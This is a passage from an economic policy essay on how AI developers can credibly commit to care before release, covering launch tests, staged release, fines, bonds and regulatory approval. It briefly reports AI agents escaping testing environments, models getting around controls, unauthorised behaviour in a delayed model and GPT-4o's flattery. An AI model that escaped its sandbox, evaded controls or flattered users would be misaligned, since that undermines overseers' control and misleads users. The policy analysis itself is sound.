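Withdrawing the product whenever a flaw gets through is a little worse than a good patch, because it destroys a useful product, but much better than a patch that the developer has misjudged. The occasional withdrawal in the last row does best of the four because it raises care and rarely takes the product away from anyone, but only if the developer believes the one-in-ten chance of withdrawal is real.

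The result also depends on the developer bearing the lost value. If users bore half of it, the developer would expect to lose 6 from a flaw, and the total cost would be 4.13. If users bore all of it, the developer would expect to lose only 1 and would take no care. A company that can move its subscribers to another of its models bears less of the lost value than one with a single product.

### Tests that block a launch

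A company can set a pass mark before it knows a model's score and refuse to launch the model if it fails. It then decides whether to launch before any customer depends on the model, although it has already spent the money on training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a "Critical" model, the same condition applies during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI says it also added a blocking test of GPT-6 Astra's alignment before employees could use the model.

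A secret pass mark commits a company to very little, because launching a model that misses it causes no public embarrassment. The word "sufficiently" also weakens the promise, because someone has to interpret it while the rest of the company is waiting to launch. The company can also change the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI described its own safety rulebook as outdated and began rewriting it. That revision came with tighter controls, but a company that can change its rules alone can also loosen them.

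OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that such a test can hold. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The circumstances made restraint easier than usual, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

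### A veto outside the product team

If a product team expects its leaders to fund any repair, the company could give the launch decision to someone who gains nothing from launching. This resembles the two-bank lending model, in which the first bank can't finance a poor project to completion alone.

OpenAI's safety group cannot veto a launch, because leadership can reject its advice. Leaders who overrule it still face some consequences if the board or the public finds out. Even a real veto can fail, because the people whose launches it blocks may control its holder's promotion, and colleagues will notice the delays it causes but not the harm it prevents.

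Outsiders are less exposed to this pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require them. These evaluators can tell the public things a company might not. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But access doesn't let evaluators block a release, so their findings will restore care only if someone else can act on them.

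### Deadlines and waiting periods

A developer could publish a deadline for repairs, for example by promising to switch off a faulty feature if it isn't fixed within 30 days. Anyone can check the date, so a broken promise would be obvious. But the easiest way for the developer to avoid the shutdown would be to install a weak patch on day 29 and declare the fault fixed. The deadline therefore needs to come with a test of the repair, preferably one judged by someone other than the developer.

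Minimum waiting periods are harder to evade. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. This wait applies to research inside the company, but a company could require a similar wait before public launches. That would guarantee time for testing, though the company might not use it well.

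An announced launch date discourages a company from taking more time before release, because missing the date is embarrassing too. OpenAI still postponed its first open-weight model in years in July 2025, a week before its scheduled release, and gave no new date. Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Being unable to patch the model after release apparently gave OpenAI a reason to delay, whereas with a hosted model that reason would have had to come from a promise. This is only one case, and OpenAI had several other products to sell in the meantime.

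### Staged release with exit rules

A staged release is a stronger commitment if the developer writes down in advance which findings would stop it from expanding, but most of its strength comes from limiting how many people have the system. In the release model, withdrawing a system from everyone loses 10 units of value and patching it loses 1. The loss from withdrawal shrinks as fewer people have the system, while the loss from patching stays the same because the developer has to write the whole patch anyway. If fewer than about a tenth of users have the system, withdrawing it loses less than patching it, so nobody has to promise withdrawal in advance because people will want to withdraw the system when the time comes.

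The developer may still repair the system and launch it more widely later, which is fine because the repair will come before most people are exposed.

The device tends to fail at the decision to widen the release, which the developer usually makes. A rule such as "expand unless we see serious problems" can justify almost any decision. The first customers may also be large companies whose staff use the system quite differently from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of the trials in their model. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

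### Fines and bonds

A fine transfers money without taking a useful product away from anyone, so the regulator would have less reason to relent than with a withdrawal. In the release model, a fine of 3 units for each flaw would make the developer bear all the harm, which would bring the total cost down to 2.61.

The fine works less well when the developer overrates its patch, because the developer then expects a smaller fine than it will receive. The total would be 4.21, worse than the 3.67 under certain withdrawal.

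A small company may be unable to pay for the harm its system causes. A bond addresses this by making the developer deposit money before launch and get it back if no serious fault appears by a set date. An independent holder would keep the money, and a written list of faults would determine who receives it. Disputes would be about whether a fault is on the list and whether the system caused the harm. The developer would also have a reason not to disclose faults it found. No AI developer seems to have posted such a bond.

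### Why taxes fail and a trial with approval succeeds

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, taxes on harm fall short because developers are more optimistic than the regulator, which can't see how optimistic each developer is.

A tax on harm after it happens would work if the regulator and the developer had the same beliefs about the harm. An optimistic developer, though, expects a small bill and releases too much. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, but it would have to charge optimists more, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist. A single rate for all developers would be about right on average but wrong for nearly all of them. That error affects the size of the first release, but the regulator can still prevent a harmful full launch later by taxing away all the revenue.

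Their alternative has two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator lets the developer release the system to everyone at once. Otherwise it caps the number of users in a trial.
2. After the trial, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer more optimistic than the regulator will want a trial larger than the cap and will therefore run one exactly at the cap.

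The best cap is κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)) users, up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the population, κ is the number of users at which learning is certain, and α describes how quickly a larger trial becomes more informative. Λ is the future benefit of knowing whether the system is safe, relative to the harm of exposing one more person now. If N and κ are both one million, α is 0.5, and the regulator sets Λ at 0.4, the cap is 40,000 users. A developer that ignored most of the harm and set Λ at 1 would choose 250,000.

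A trial of 40,000 would reveal the harm only 20% of the time. If it reveals nothing, the regulator still believes the risk is too high for a full release and orders a withdrawal. In this example, the regulator would withdraw at least 80% of the systems it sent to trial, including some good ones. The model has only two periods, but a real regulator could run a second, larger trial.

The regulator in this model chooses the best policy at each stage without committing to anything in advance. Its threat to withdraw the system is credible because the model leaves out the main difficulty with withdrawal, which is that users grow dependent on the system. Leaving this out is reasonable for a short trial with few users, but much less so for a product that people have used for a year. The model's measure of success is also based on the regulator's beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator would make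 the policy too strict.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that taxes based on actual harm work well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two mostly agree. Approval works better when they disagree widely, when harm is hard to trace to one model, or when developers can't pay for it. If a release is irreversible, their policy reduces to allowing it only if the expected benefits exceed the harms.

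An approval rule gives the launch decision to someone who doesn't profit from the launch, and makes it illegal to launch without approval. European car regulation works this way. The approver can still lack expertise or become too close to the industry. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the US government was preparing a process for evaluating models before release in August 2026, but companies didn't yet know how long it would take. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out such evaluations, but these would amount to approval only if the agency could block a release.

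### Rescue on conditions

Sweden's grants to 36 troubled municipalities help show whether conditions can keep a rescue from encouraging carelessness. To get the money, a municipality first had to cut its costs and balance its budget.

Dietrichson and Ellegård estimated what would have happened to each municipality without the programme by comparing it with a weighted mix of other municipalities that resembled it beforehand (the synthetic control method). Many more municipalities substantially reduced their costs per resident than substantially increased them, and costs fell on average. A separate analysis of net revenues supported this result. Dietrichson and Ellegård conclude that conditional bailouts needn't erode discipline and may even create it.

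The study covers the municipalities that took part and offers less evidence about those that watched and may have concluded that help was available. If the onlookers spent more freely, the comparison would also make the 36 participants look more disciplined than they were. Lower costs could reflect poorer services as well as better management.

For an AI developer, the conditions should apply to its next launch, not to the patch, because delaying the patch would harm users. After a serious fault, the developer would repair the system at once, but before releasing anything new it would have to explain the cause, add a test that would have caught the fault, and let an outsider confirm the repair. A regulator or a large customer could require this. The developer might meet the conditions only on paper, as companies do with many audits, but a new test has some value even if the developer adds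 it reluctantly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended. Before a public launch, OpenAI tests the model further and examines the alerts from internal use. The company admits that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

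This is close to a staged release with launch-blocking tests, and the company has acted on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. It restarted one large run on August 28. But OpenAI writes the requirements and judges whether it has met them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change.

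Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, Nolan reports. Amodei describes these as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", so they are not yet commitments.

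Amodei argues that reputation might make these commitments last. He says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take an interest in the practice. By the same logic, a company that abandoned the practice would lose the staff it had attracted. Some staff have already left Anthropic, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day it went public.

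The announcement didn't seem to hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, Ortutay reports. The rise doesn't establish that markets reward caution, since rumours of a major Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend.

### What others can enforce

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Nobody outside OpenAI | Everything |
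| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Nobody outside Anthropic | Everything |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Its own safety framework and risk criteria |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The state attorney general | Its own framework, if it publishes the reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Its own safety protocol |

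Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way. Signatories commit to assess a model's severe risks before launch and to release it only if they find those risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the Commission, which can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so their voluntary commitments are legally binding while they remain in the framework. A developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat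 violations. Neither state decides whether a model is safe enough to launch.

These rules also cover only the gravest dangers. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match the European and Californian rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The flattery in GPT-4o would probably not have qualified. OpenAI keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further than the law, and says it will continue to revise that document, so it can change those promises alone.

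A court order could bind a company more tightly than a policy it publishes itself, because the company could not revise the order on its own. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments, and that the state asked for an order requiring safeguards.

### Promises loosened under competition

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Axios reports. In the new version, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Similarly, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

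The argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops may lose its customers to a careless one. However, it applies most strongly when competition is fierce, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut its testing. A promise that lapses under those conditions will do little to make developers more careful before release, since they know in advance that they will have rivals.

Anthropic's delay nine months later shows that a company can drop a promise to pause and still slow down. But Anthropic chose to delay when it could see what it would lose by delaying, whereas a commitment would have bound it before it knew this.

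A rule that applied to every company would remove competition as an excuse for releasing models with too little care. Amodei now wants governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards whether or not governments support them. Voluntary standards would help as long as every company kept to them, but if one company left, the others would have a competitive reason to leave too.

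Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of the whole strategy. He argues that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate, so a race to match them would not achieve enough. He agrees with Amodei that new regulation should leave existing liability in place and let states go further than federal law. Amodei holds that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, which would preserve a reason to take care where the rules are too weak.

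### What commitments cost

Any test that blocks faulty models will block some good ones. Suppose a test blocks 90% of faulty models and 10% of good ones. If 20 models in 100 are faulty, it blocks 18 faulty models and 8 good ones. If developers become more careful and only 5 in 100 are faulty, it blocks an average of 4.5 faulty models and 9.5 good ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models are good. A test that makes developers more careful can therefore look less useful over time, and companies will press to remove it.

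Delaying a release is a bigger disadvantage in a close race. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay could use up a quarter of a six-month lead. Users also wait longer for the model's benefits.

A fixed rule can't reflect what developers learn after writing it. OpenAI probably needed to rewrite its framework in August, since its models had found ways around controls that it had expected to hold. Rule changes become dangerous when they apply to a model that is about to launch. A company could apply stricter rules at once but delay looser ones by six months, by which time it would have launched or abandoned the model that prompted the change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the companies' policies commonly include procedures for their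 own revision, so the delay could be added to those procedures.

Commitments can also protect the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Guerreiro and colleagues list capture by dominant companies and high compliance costs among the risks of regulation. Limits on the most capable models would at least affect the leaders first, including Anthropic. But paperwork, embedded evaluators and bonds cost a large company little and could keep a small one out of the market.

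A regulator could reduce this problem by making the requirements grow with the number of users. A start-up running a trial with 10,000 people would then deposit a hundredth of the bond required of a company with a million users. This would work for faults such as bad medical advice, which do more harm as more people use the system, but not for a model that could help a single user build a weapon.
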